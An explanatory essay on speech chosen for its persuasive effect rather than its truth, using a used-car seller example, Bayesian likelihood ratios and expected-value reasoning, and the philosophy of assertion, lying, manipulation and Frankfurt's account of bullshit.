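# Speech optimised to be believed rather than to be true

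## What a listener learns from an honest statement

Speech is optimised to be believed when the speaker chooses sentences for what he gains if the listener believes them, regardless of whether they are true. It is closely related to lying, bluffing and self-deception, and philosophers, game theorists and psychologists have each studied parts of it under different names. The standard for comparison is the ordinary case, in which somebody who knows something passes it on.

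Four used-car sellers might each tell a buyer, "The gearbox was replaced last year." The careful seller found the replacement in the service records. The lying seller also checked the records and knows the gearbox wasn't replaced. The indifferent seller doesn't know whether it was replaced and makes the claim because it helps sell cars. The self-persuaded seller has no more evidence than the indifferent one, but has convinced himself the claim is true because he wants it to be. The buyer hears the same sentence in the same tone from all four, so what she can learn from it depends on which seller she has met.

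### Assertion, belief and the speaker's two models

All four sellers make an assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. A seller who says "If the gearbox was replaced last year, it will outlast the rest of the car" does not claim that the gearbox was replaced. This distinction between saying a clause and asserting it goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Assertion also differs from belief, the state of taking something to be so. In a 2003 review of the philosopher Bernard Williams's book *Truth and Truthfulness* in The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn notes that a person can easily decide to assert what he knows to be false but cannot decide to believe it.

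A speaker who asserts something still presents himself as believing it. "The gearbox was replaced last year, but I don't believe it was" could be true, but anyone who says it undermines his own claim. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. The buyer can therefore reasonably take each seller to believe what he says, although only the careful seller and the self-persuaded one do.

A speaker's world model is his set of beliefs about the world. His listener model is his separate picture of what the other person believes now and will believe and do on hearing a given sentence. Young children have trouble keeping the two apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes an experiment, published by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith in 1985, in which a child watches Sally hide a marble in a covered basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When asked where Sally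 will look for it, children under about four point to the box, where the marble is, while older children point to the basket, where Sally thinks it is.

The indifferent seller may have an excellent listener model. He knows that buyers dread gearbox bills and relax when they hear of a recent replacement. His world model contains nothing about this particular gearbox, but he can still say it was replaced because he picks the sentence by its effect. The careful seller also needs a listener model, to choose the few facts that matter to the buyer from the hundreds of true things he could say about the car, so having one is no sign of dishonesty.

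### Why words can carry information

Speakers can lie or be wrong, so why should a hearer take anybody's word? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats this as a real puzzle. It reports one moral answer, from a reading of Kant, that people have a presumptive duty not to distrust one another. Even if this is right, it would not help the buyer set a price, because she needs to know whether the sentence is evidence.

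Yudkowsky, in *What Is Evidence?* (2007), defines evidence as an event tied by cause and effect to the thing one wants to know about, so that the event happens differently when the thing is different. A machine that beeps for the winning lottery numbers is worthless if it also beeps for the losing ones. An honest statement is evidence because a chain of causes ties it to the fact. A mechanic fits a gearbox and records it in the service book; the careful seller reads the entry, believes it, and tells the buyer, who believes it too. If the mechanic had not fitted the gearbox, the book would have had no entry and the careful seller would have said something else. The indifferent seller says the same thing about every car, so the buyer learns nothing about the gearbox from him.

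The philosopher Peter Pagin builds this dependence into his account of assertion. On his view, an utterance informs when the speaker makes it in part because it is true, and the hearer responds by raising her confidence in it to above one half. An assertion is an utterance that appears informative in this sense by default, so speakers can exploit that appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Pagin's division of the account between speaker and hearer somewhat controversial, but the speaker's half is what matters for the buyer.

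How much should she raise her confidence? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer most simply in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after hearing the sentence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the seller says the sentence if the gearbox was replaced, divided by the probability that he says it if it was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that evidence supports a hypothesis if and only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

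Suppose the buyer starts out thinking the sentence is 50% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 1. Over many cars, the careful seller says it 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, because he and the clerks sometimes make mistakes. His likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so her odds rise to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The indifferent seller says the sentence whether or not it is true, so his ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 50%.

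A seller's claim can be uninformative even if he doesn't make it to every customer. If he mentions a new gearbox to 60% of them, depending on how nervous they look, the ratio is 0.6/0.6 and the buyer learns nothing, provided that customers' nervousness is unrelated to whether the gearbox was replaced. The careful seller is informative even when he is silent. If the buyer knows he would have mentioned a replacement and he doesn't, the ratio is 0.05/0.95 and her belief that the gearbox is new drops from 50% to 5%. These ratios don't depend on the buyer's initial belief. A more pessimistic friend who starts at 20% and hears the careful seller say the gearbox is new multiplies her odds by the same 19 and ends at about 83%, so she and the buyer can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the car.

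Whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether a listener learns from it. If the indifferent seller happens to be right, the buyer has heard a true statement and learnt nothing from it. A false statement can also be informative. The review of Williams's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an imaginary person in a primitive society who shouts that a bear is coming whenever an enemy approaches in a bear costume. Every shout is false, but the people who hear it and run are better off because the shouts depend on real danger, which is what they care about. A thermometer with its scale printed upside down is informative in the same way to anyone who knows about the misprint.

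The figure of 19 depends on two links, one from the gearbox to the seller's belief and one from his belief to his words. If his beliefs about gearboxes are right 95% of the time, whether the gearbox is new or old, and he always says what he believes, the buyer ends up 95% confident in his claim. If he also misreports his belief one time in twenty, her confidence falls to 90.5%. If either link breaks completely, she is back at 50%. A self-persuaded seller can break the first link even though he says exactly what he believes. If he would have come to believe that the gearbox was new in any car he had to sell, his belief is no more likely when it is new than when it is old, so his sincere statement gives the buyer no information about the gearbox.

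All of this assumes that the buyer knows the seller's habits, but she usually faces different kinds of sellers and has to guess which kind is talking.

### What honesty asks beyond avoiding falsehood

Williams called the two links accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy is the virtue of taking care over one's beliefs by looking for the best evidence within reason, weighing it impartially and staying open to evidence on the other side. Sincerity is the virtue of saying what one believes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Williams argues for both from the need to cooperate. People who live together see different things from where they stand and do better if they pool what they see, which requires trust and therefore truthful speakers. The reviewer accepts this but objects that the argument shows only that truthfulness is useful, while Williams also wanted to hold that it is valuable in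 itself. The objection does not affect the buyer, who only needs truthfulness to be useful.

Philosophers disagree about which norm governs assertion, and so about whether a speaker is at fault whenever he says something false. On Timothy Williamson's influential view, one must assert only what one knows. Rival norms require that the statement be true, that the speaker believe it, or that he have good grounds for it. These norms give different results for the four sellers. Suppose a clerk once copied another car's repair into the careful seller's book, so that his statement is false through no fault of his own. He still breaks the truth norm, whereas the indifferent seller would satisfy it if his statement happened to be true. The self-persuaded seller satisfies the belief norm. Only the norm of good grounds matches how a sensible buyer would judge all four.

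Early experiments on ordinary speakers seemed to support a norm requiring statements to be true. John Turri (2013) described a woman, Maria, whose inventory wrongly listed a 1990 Rolex among her watches, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she had one. Most participants said no. Later studies by Reuter and Brössel and by Markus Kneer asked instead whether such a statement was permissible, and most people said it was. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) found that the results probably differed because participants had read "should" as a question about what would serve Maria's aims. When the question was reworded to avoid this reading, participants' judgments depended on whether the speaker had good grounds for the statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the matter leans toward a norm requiring good grounds but is still open. McGinn reaches a similar conclusion without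 experiments. In The New York Review of Books, he argues that we owe one another respect for the evidence, since evidence is our only route to the truth.

If grounds are what count, a speaker ought to show the listener how good his are. Suppose half the cars the careful seller calls re-geared have a plain entry in the book, which makes him 95% sure, and half have a smudged line that might read "gearbox" or "clutch", which leaves him 70% sure. If he says flatly that each car is re-geared, he is right 82.5% of the time, and a buyer who knows his habits can be only 82.5% sure about any of them. If he adds "I think" for the smudged entries, she can be 95% sure about some cars and 70% sure about the others, just as he is. How much doubt is worth voicing depends on the stakes. Someone serving a curry that he half remembers cooking for a vegan dinner can tell a friend who mildly dislikes cheese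 that there is none in it, but a friend with a deadly allergy needs to know that the cook only half remembers.

An honest speaker also stays answerable afterwards. Robert Brandom and John MacFarlane hold that asserting something commits the speaker to giving grounds for it when fairly challenged, and that the only way out of this commitment is to withdraw the assertion. When someone asks the careful seller "How do you know?", he fetches the book. If he is shown that the entry belongs to another car, he takes his statement back. A seller who would stand by his statement whatever document he was shown has revealed that it does not depend on documents. When a seller is known to retract, listeners have more reason to believe the statements he leaves standing.

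A speaker can avoid every known falsehood and still choose which truths to tell according to what will make the sale. Some advocates of candour call this shallow honesty. They contrast it with deep honesty, which means explaining what one actually believes instead of trying to persuade, and leaving the response to the other person. Part of their case is that the listener knows things the speaker does not. A car buyer whose brother rebuilds gearboxes, for example, may care much more about rust than about the gearbox. A seller who leaves things out to produce one reaction makes no use of that knowledge. He is also likely to overestimate how well he can persuade, because the sentence he expects to work best is often one whose effect he has misjudged.

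*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which a listener chooses one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. A speaker who knows all the values may send one message, such as that blue is worth minus two. When the speaker aimed only to give the listener accurate beliefs, every message was true, and the listener picked the best object half the time, for an average reward of 0.54. When the speaker aimed to get the listener to pick the best object, only a third of the messages were true, but the listener picked it 77% of the time, for an average reward of 1.18. But when the listener used the resulting beliefs to choose from other sets of objects, the average reward was 0.49 after the second speaker's messages and 0.54 after the truthful speaker's.

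That loss is small compared with the gain, and both speakers were on the listener's side. The listener also took every message at face value, whereas a buyer would learn to discount the source. The truthful speaker did so poorly on the immediate choice because it picked true messages at random, whether or not they were relevant, which is not what people mean when they recommend candour. When Sumers and colleagues had a speaker consider both the listener's beliefs and a wider range of choices the listener might face, the speaker became more truthful. Steering the listener works best when the speaker cares about only one decision, as a man selling one car to a stranger does.

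Full candour can leave people much worse off, which is the main objection to asking for it. A seller who mentions the failing clutch as well as the new gearbox will get less for the car. McGinn thinks this risk is part of sincerity, which is not calculated to benefit the speaker. Asked by an acquaintance about a missing $100 bill, the sincere person blurts out where it is, though a quick lie would have left him $100 richer. Candour can also hurt the listener, who may not want to hear why someone turned her down for a date, or third parties, when the person asking means them harm. Defenders of deep honesty grant all this. They think how much of it to practise depends on the situation, and that it permits silence and tact. It also permits a speaker to declare his interest, so the seller need not recite every fault if he tells the buyer plainly that he is there to sell the car and that she should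 have a mechanic inspect it.

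## Choosing sentences by what belief in them would bring

The indifferent seller has several things he could say about the car, and he says the one he expects to benefit him most.

### The selection rule

From the sentences available, he picks the one with the highest value of

chance that the buyer believes it × gain if she does

Suppose the seller has time for one sentence before the buyer walks on to the next car. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she will believe "The gearbox was replaced last year", and that he can charge her $500 more if she does. That sentence is worth 0.8 × $500 = $400 to him on average. She is more likely to believe "It has had one owner", at 90%, but it would add only $200 to the price. It is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 on average, so he tells her about the gearbox.

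Both figures come from his model of the listener, so fitting a new gearbox overnight would change neither. He doesn't need to do any arithmetic, because a habit from earlier sales would lead him to the same sentence, possibly without his noticing that he was choosing.

The facts can still affect his choice through what the buyer can notice. If the gearbox whines on the test drive, the chance that she believes him might fall to 20%. The sentence about the gearbox would then be worth only 100, and he would switch to the one about the single owner. He is responding to the whine, though, so if the gearbox were worn but ran quietly, the sentence would keep its value of 400.

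### When a false claim can cost the speaker

Now suppose the buyer can come back. If the claim about the gearbox is false, she has a 60% chance of finding out, and the refund and lost custom would then cost the seller $800. The sentence is still worth $400 to him if it is true, but if it is false it is worth $400 − 0.6 × $800 = −$80. He can no longer work out its value from his listener model alone, so he has to find out about the gearbox. The threat of exposure makes the truth matter to his choice, even though he cares about it no more than before.

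The threat of exposure has to be large enough. With a 40% chance of exposure, a false claim would still bring him $80, and he would go on making it about every car. Even at 60%, he may make the claim without checking. If he thinks the gearbox is as likely to be new as old, making the claim unchecked is worth $160 on average, while checking first and keeping quiet if it is false is worth $200. Looking at the service book is therefore worth $40 to him. If that would take an afternoon he values at more than $40, he makes the claim without looking, and the buyer learns nothing from it.

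The seller has more reason to look in the book if he also has something true and attractive to fall back on. Say he knows that the car has had one owner. If he doesn't check the gearbox, his best choice is now to mention the single owner, which is worth $180. If he checks, he can make the $400 claim about the gearbox half the time and mention the single owner the other half, for an average of $290. Looking in the book is now worth the difference, $110.

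The penalty also has to fall more on false claims than on true ones. If customers won refunds just as often when the seller had told the truth, the sentence would be worth −80 whether or not it was true, and he would stop mentioning gearboxes whatever their condition. Similarly, if customers punished bad news whether or not it was true, he would learn only to avoid giving it.

The seller can also change his wording. Zack Davis, in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, points out that people rarely need to say anything that others could prove false. Davis thinks that someone who has sworn never to lie but still wants to mislead will turn to whatever deception the oath allows. The seller might say "The gearbox feels like new". Suppose this impresses buyers less and is worth 240, but has only a 5% chance of getting him into trouble if the gearbox is old. Allowing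 for that risk, it is worth 200 even when it misleads, compared with −80 for the plain falsehood.

Davis's own example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a state research institute wants to discredit a rival's new alloy. The institute announces that a sudden crack after long use "may be possible" and that further study would be of value. Nobody can refute this, and the public concludes that the metal is dangerous. The example is fictional, but the incentives support it. A penalty for provable falsehoods improves statements that are precise enough to be proved false, but it also makes vaguer statements more attractive.

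### What would make the speaker say the opposite?

A buyer who can't see the seller's calculation can still ask what would have to change for him to say the opposite. This counterfactual test is often set out as four "simulacrum levels". The name comes from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's 1981 book *Simulacra and Simulation*, about signs that lose their connection to what they once stood for. The bloggers who adapted his scheme changed it considerably. For example, four people might say "That make has bad gearboxes" for four different reasons.

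| Level | Speaker | Why he says it | What would make him say the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mechanic | He has seen many of them fail | Evidence that they last |
| 2 | A dealer in a rival make | It sends buyers to his own cars | Buyers reacting to it the other way |
| 3 | A member of the rival make's owners' club | People in the club say it | The club taking the other view |
| 4 | A newcomer choosing which club to court | This club can do the most for him | More to gain from a different club |

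The rival dealer's remark is speech optimised to be believed, because he needs the buyer to take it as information about gearboxes and act on it. The club member is showing whose side he is on, and doesn't much mind whether anyone forms a view about gearboxes.

Some critics would replace the four levels with a two-by-two grid. One axis separates talk about the physical world from talk that shows who is allied with whom, and the other separates speakers who sincerely report either of these from speakers who say whatever will have the effect they want. The critics object that numbering the levels suggests a progression, in which people or whole societies begin with truth and slide down to the fourth level. They see little reason to believe this, since our ancestors may well have kept track of alliances before they had language. They also think that level four has picked up an extra claim, that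 people who live by such talk lose the ability to plan or reason. That might be true of some politicians and managers, but it would need to be investigated.

Defenders of the levels reply that the grid is too tidy, because much of the talk at level four involves no calculation and people just say what feels like the thing to say. They may be right, but that would be a reason to study such people separately, not to build a theory of their decline into the definition. The grid keeps every distinction from the levels that a buyer asking about gearboxes needs, though it still leaves out another distinction that matters to her.

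Level two doesn't distinguish a seller who hides the truth from one who is indifferent to it. Suppose a car has rust under the left-hand door. A seller who wants to hide the rust has to know where it is, so that he can praise the paintwork on the right and lead the buyer round that side. If the rust were on the right, he would lead her to the left. The indifferent seller doesn't consider where the rust is. Both sellers would change what they say if buyers' tastes changed, so a question about buyers' reactions can't separate them. We can separate them by asking whether the speaker would say something else if the facts changed and he learnt of it, while the buyers stayed the same. The mechanic would, to correct himself, and the seller hiding the rust would, to keep misleading the buyer. The indifferent seller would say the same thing as before, and only he follows the selection rule in its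 pure form.

Most remarks also serve more than one purpose. The mechanic may enjoy agreeing with his friends in the club, so changing his mind might take more evidence than it should. His result on the test is then a matter of degree.

### Hard cases for the definition

A true sentence can fall under the definition, because the definition concerns how the speaker selects a sentence. This is easy to accept when the sentence is true by accident, but harder when the speaker seeks out good arguments because they work. Michael Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) discusses a politician, first described by Moti Gorin, who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them. His earlier paper *(Online) Manipulation* defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a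 certain method, and who disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for it. Such a manipulator would typically have used the same method if it had revealed none.

Klenk's verdict on the politician's motives seems fair, but her voters may still learn something from her. If they can tell a sound argument from an unsound one, her chance of persuading them depends on whether her argument is sound, and she has to find that out before she speaks. Their checking constrains her as the threat of a refund constrained the seller. If they stopped checking, her arguments would get worse even though her motives hadn't changed.

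Klenk's category is also wider than speech optimised to be believed. In one of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He is trying to make her feel guilty, but he may be sincere, and she may believe him while knowing what he is doing.

An advertiser can spend months on research without checking whether a slogan is true. Klenk used to call manipulation "careless" influence, but gave up the word because it made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. Their care goes into modelling the listener. A toothpaste company that tries fifty slogans on shoppers and keeps "Dentists recommend it" has learnt a lot about what persuades shoppers, but not whether the claim is true. The copywriter may have believed all fifty slogans, but his sincerity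 doesn't make the chosen one trustworthy, because the company selected it afterwards from sales figures that would have been the same whether or not dentists recommended the toothpaste.

Some political slogans raise the opposite difficulty because they seem to work without anyone believing them. Chouraqui (2026), in *What Post-Truth Politics Does to the Belief-Desire Model*, defines post-truth politics as a situation in which speech wins support whether or not the audience believes it. His main example is Sidney Powell, a lawyer for Donald Trump, who said that Dominion's voting machines had helped to falsify the 2020 presidential election. When Dominion sued her for $1.3 billion, she argued that "no reasonable person" would take her statements as fact. Chouraqui also cites the journalist Salena Zito's remark that Trump's supporters take him seriously but not literally.

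If a slogan gains nothing from belief, the selection rule doesn't describe it. A politician's gain from a slogan can come partly from listeners who believe it and partly from listeners who don't but like hearing it:

value = gain from an unbeliever + chance of belief × (extra gain from a believer)

When the extra gain is zero, the speaker doesn't care whether anyone believes him, and the slogan is the same kind of speech as the club member's remark about gearboxes. When it is large, the slogan is ordinary speech optimised to be believed, with some cheering added. Powell's case doesn't show which kind her claims were. Her lawyers gave their account of how listeners took her words when a court might otherwise have made her pay for them, and a claim that nobody was meant to believe something can itself be chosen for what it brings. Chouraqui grants that the defence was faulty, and uses it only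 to distinguish speech that is held to a standard of truth from speech that isn't.

A speaker with some scruples may still say the same thing as a speaker with none. Suppose the seller knows the gearbox is old and would pay $100 to avoid saying something false. The false claim about the gearbox is then worth $300 to him instead of $400. That is still more than the $180 he would get from the true claim about the single owner, so he makes the false one. He would switch only if avoiding the falsehood were worth more than $220 to him. The buyer therefore learns no more from him than from a seller without scruples. If a true claim worth $350 were available, he would make it, while the seller without scruples would still make the false one. Strictly, only the seller without scruples fits the definition, but in practice one has to ask of each choice whether the truth mattered enough to change what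 the speaker said.

### Is all speech chosen for its effects?

A broader objection is that the definition applies to everyone. Davis asks how often a person's speech is partly optimised for something other than giving listeners useful information, and answers, "Every time you open your mouth". Even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good and leave out their most embarrassing secrets. In *Assume Bad Faith* he adds that hidden motives are so common that excluding everyone who had them would leave nobody in society.

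He is surely right about the motives, but a speaker can choose a subject for its effect and still base what they say about it on the facts, as the careful seller does with the gearbox.

People disagree more sharply when the belief would have good effects. Suppose a charity that repairs cars for poor families says it delivered 2,000 last year, and a volunteer who has seen the records says publicly that it delivered 150. A supporter tells her that she shouldn't say so, even if it's true, because donors will give less and families will go without. People who want to keep such appeals to consequences out of factual arguments point out that this is not evidence about the number of cars. The supporter also assumes that the charity does good work, which the number would help to settle, since at 150 cars the donors' money might do more elsewhere. And if people generally protect good causes this way,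 his own high opinion of the charity may rest on what others chose to tell him in order to protect it.

Those who argue like this accept that a community should weigh consequences when it makes general rules, about privacy for instance, and that anyone may keep quiet. Their opponents answer that the charity is too easy a case, because there the truth does more good than harm. A harder case is a researcher whose small trial hints that a new vaccine is dangerous, at a time when false scares about vaccines are spreading. She has good reason to tell regulators and other researchers before the newspapers, but that is a choice about whom to tell and when, and it doesn't require her to misstate the result to any of them.

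Defenders of tuned public messaging argue that a writer who always gives his least popular opinions will lose his readers, and then his candour reaches no one. They add that if people are told that something they doubt implies something they dislike, many will reject the first claim, so a writer who cares most about that claim may do better to leave the second out. But this reasoning works equally well for any conclusion, including that a certain brand of cola is the best, so readers have to hope that the writer chose well which belief to promote.

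*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (2026) makes a practical case against choosing messages for their effect. The Overton window is the range of opinions people can voice without being treated as extreme. Strategists often try to move it by saying something other than what they think, but the essay argues that they can't predict the results. Some activists who adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" in 2020 expected an extreme demand to make moderate reforms look reasonable. Instead, their opponents attributed the slogan to every Democratic candidate, and the moderate reforms suffered by association.

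Under the selection rule, the strategist multiplies two guesses. A car dealer can base his guesses on hundreds of past customers, but someone who wants to shift public opinion over several years has hardly any evidence, because each listener's reaction changes how others react and rivals are trying to steer the same public. The essay warns that such stories are easy to tell with hindsight, and the same criticism can be made of its own account of the slogan, since some of those who shouted it also meant it literally. Its argument is stronger when it says that a plain claim gives opponents something to test, so the speaker finds out where he was wrong. It leaves open whether the advice holds for diplomats and professional campaigners, who have more practice and quicker feedback.

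A reader's comment on the essay points out that some tuning is harmless. The phrase "grown, not crafted", from a book about the dangers of AI, was chosen for its effect on people without technical knowledge, and it helps them understand that AI systems are produced by training rather than designed part by part.

That suggests a better reply to Davis. Every speaker wants some effect, and what matters is whether the effect he wants depends on the listener ending up with a more accurate belief. To put this into the selection rule, let p be the speaker's own probability that the sentence is true. Its value is then

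chance she believes it × (p × gain from a true belief + (1 − p) × gain from a false belief)

The indifferent seller gains $500 if the buyer believes him, whether or not his claim is true, so he has no reason to find out how likely it is to be true. But if a climber tells the partner on his rope that a hold is solid, and she believes him, the result for him depends on whether he is right. If he is, they save time, which might be worth $500 to him. If he is wrong, they both fall, which might be as bad for him as losing $10,000. Even if he is entirely selfish, he should say the hold is solid only if he is more than 95% sure. The shared rope gives him a reason to care whether his claim is true, just as the threat of a refund gave the seller one.

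The reply also gives a rough test for tuned messages: whether they would still work if the speaker explained why he chose them. "Grown, not crafted" would pass, but a message would fail if the explanation were "I am saying less than I believe so that you will accept the rest later."

Accuracy, honesty and benefit do not always go together. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, deception and damage by what one must know to identify them. Identifying a lie requires only the message's accepted meaning, while identifying deception requires a model of how the audience interprets the message, and identifying damage requires looking at the consequences. Under these definitions, a lie need not deceive anyone, and a speaker can deceive without lying.

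Judging a message purely by its effect on the listener can go wrong even when both sides are cooperating. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, shows this for theories that define deception by what signals do, including the philosopher Brian Skyrms's. When a sender and receiver share a channel but want somewhat different things from it, these theories count some arrangements as deceptive even though they exploit nobody. For example, a harbourmaster with only one warning flag might raise it for both gales and fog. On a foggy day the fishermen think a gale is more likely than it is, and some stay ashore who could have worked safely inside the bay. Yet with only one flag this may be the best system for everybody, and the harbourmaster looks at the weather before he raises it. Any judgement of the message therefore has to consider what the speaker is aiming at and what his choice depends on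 over many occasions, since one listener's loss of accuracy on one day proves little.

A kind motive doesn't make a sentence chosen for its effect any more informative. A doctor who tells every child "This won't hurt" wants to keep the child calm, and that doesn't depend on the sentence being true. He may be justified in saying it, but because he would say it before any injection, a child who has worked this out learns nothing from him about whether the next one will hurt.

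## How such speech differs from lying

A doctor who tells every child "This won't hurt" before an injection is lying if he believes it will hurt, but a doctor who says it without ever having thought about whether it will may not be lying. Philosophers have tried to say exactly how these two doctors differ and which does more harm.

### What a lie requires

No definition of lying is universally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), but the most widely accepted one has four conditions. A person lies if she makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. A car seller who silently paints over rust deceives the buyer but hasn't lied, because he hasn't stated anything.

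On this definition a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks the man is with cousins, so he lies and says the man is in the cemetery, which turns out to be true.

Philosophers argue most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a witness at the trial of a violent criminal gives false testimony because she fears that his friends will kill her. She doesn't want anyone in court to believe her, so by the standard definition she hasn't lied, which many philosophers find absurd. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who has openly bragged about cheating. The dean knows that he cheated but fears a lawsuit and will punish him only if he confesses, so the student denies it to the dean. Carson concludes that people can lie without intending to deceive.

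Some defenders of the standard definition reply that these are lies only in a loose sense. Jennifer Lackey argues instead that such speakers intend to be deceptive because they intend to conceal information. Her view keeps the link between lying and deception, but only by broadening "deceptive" to include a student who doesn't want anyone to believe anything false.

Other definitions of lying keep the intention to deceive but change what the deception is about. A crime boss who secretly thinks one of his men is a police informant tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss wants the man to think that his boss believes this, but doesn't expect the man to believe it. Bernard Williams's definition counts this as a lie, because for Williams a liar misleads people about what he himself believes.

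Definitions of lying differ on whether a liar must think his statement false or merely fail to think it true. Suppose a car seller says the gearbox is new to make a sale, but has no opinion about whether it is. By the standard definition he isn't lying, because he doesn't think his statement false. Carson and Seana Shiffrin hold that anyone who flatly asserts what he doesn't believe is lying, whether or not he thinks it false. They have a point, because the seller does present himself as believing what he says. But calling him a liar leaves no word to distinguish him from a seller who has read the service book and knows the gearbox isn't new.

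### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech "bullshit" in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986, reissued as a short book in 2005). He begins with the politer word "humbug", which Max Black had defined as a deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes that falls "short of lying".

Liars misrepresent their own minds too. If a man with empty pockets says he has twenty dollars and his friend believes him, she has one false belief about what is in his pockets and another about what he thinks is in them. As Frankfurt reads Black, humbug is mainly meant to produce the second kind of false belief, about the speaker's mind. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who declares that the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, "created a new beginning for mankind". The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot with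 deep feelings about his country. He hardly cares what they believe about American history, and he isn't trying to give them beliefs about it that he thinks are false.

Frankfurt thinks Black's definition fits the orator but misses the central point, which he finds in a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the 1930s Wittgenstein visited his friend Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out. When she croaked that she felt like a run-over dog, he answered in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt admits that Wittgenstein may have been joking, and that he was absurdly intolerant if he wasn't. If he was serious, Frankfurt thinks he was bothered that Pascal wasn't trying to describe anything correctly. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. Pascal wasn't lying, because she really did feel bad, and she hadn't made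 a careless mistake, because a person who makes a mistake is at least trying to describe something correctly.

Pascal's remark is an odd example, because hardly anyone would take it as a report about dogs. In the "bull sessions" Frankfurt himself discusses, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to find out how it feels to say them and how the others react. They speak with little regard for truth, but everybody knows it, so Frankfurt doesn't count their talk as bullshit. By the same standard, Pascal's remark isn't bullshit either, unless her listener mistakes a figure of speech for a description.

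Frankfurt compares a bullshitter's statements to counterfeits, which can be perfect copies and are objectionable only because of how they were made. What a bullshitter says may be true, and he may not be trying to deceive anyone about the facts or his opinion of them. Frankfurt thinks a bullshitter must hide what he is up to, and for this reason puts bullshitting closer to bluffing than to lying. Unlike a liar, who hides that he is leading us away from the truth as he sees it, a bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether he is leading us towards the truth or away from it. The indifferent seller would be happy for the buyer to be right about the gearbox, but he can't let her find out that he knows nothing about it.

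Frankfurt also explains the difference by what counts as a reason for speaking. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. St Augustine described a rare type of liar who lies for the pleasure of it, and so treats falsity as a reason to speak. A bullshitter does not treat it as a reason either way. For the seller with scruples, who would pay $100 to avoid a falsehood, making a claim is worth $100 less if he knows it is false. Falsity would make the claim worth more to Augustine's liar and would not change its worth to a bullshitter.

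### One falsehood or a whole story

A liar usually replaces one truth with one falsehood and has to make it fit the truths around it. Suppose the lying seller says that the car's gearbox was replaced, knowing that it is the original, and the buyer asks who did the work. He can't name the garage that services the car, because she might ring it. He can't say that it happened in March, because the service book has an entry from April about gearbox noise. He needs to know these facts to work round them. The indifferent seller can answer without knowing any of them, by saying whatever sounds plausible, such as that a previous owner had it done at a garage that has since closed.

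Frankfurt calls the liar's work a craft and the bullshitter's an art, which he thinks is why people talk of "bullshit artists". He doesn't claim that the art is easier, and it can be riskier. Suppose a buyer has a 10% chance of spotting any one false detail, independently of the others. If a seller gives her five false details instead of one, her chance of catching at least one rises from 10% to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Inventing surrounding details works best when listeners can't check them or don't.

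Bullshitters also benefit when listeners are forgiving. In Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, a father advises his son, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Frankfurt suggests that the father may have been thinking of the consequences, because people often shrug at bullshit but take lies as a personal insult. Frankfurt leaves readers to work out why, and Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, offers an answer based on responsibility. Speakers normally have to answer for what they say, which pushes them to care about truth. Liars have to accept that responsibility, while bullshitters are indifferent to it and often escape it because others tolerate them. She thinks this tolerance may depend on the setting, the wording of the claim and the speaker's social position.

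When buyers tolerate false claims, making them can become profitable. A false claim about the gearbox had an expected value of −$80 for the seller when he stood to gain $400, with a 60% chance of exposure and an $800 penalty. If buyers treat the claim as sales talk and exposure costs him only $300, its expected value rises to $400 − 0.6 × $300 = $220, and he no longer has any reason to check the service book.

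### Is bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lies?

Frankfurt says that it is. His argument runs as follows:

1. A liar must have a view of what is true, and he shapes his statement in response to it.
2. A bullshitter makes assertions without paying attention to whether they are true.
3. People who do this too often may lose their normal habit of attending to how things are.
4. So bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying.

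A liar needs a view of what is true, but that view can be mistaken or poorly supported. Sartre's prisoner was wrong about where his comrade was. A man who lies about his neighbour may have based his own opinion of her on gossip he never checked. He responds to what he believes are the facts, but he may be no closer to the truth than someone who has no opinion.

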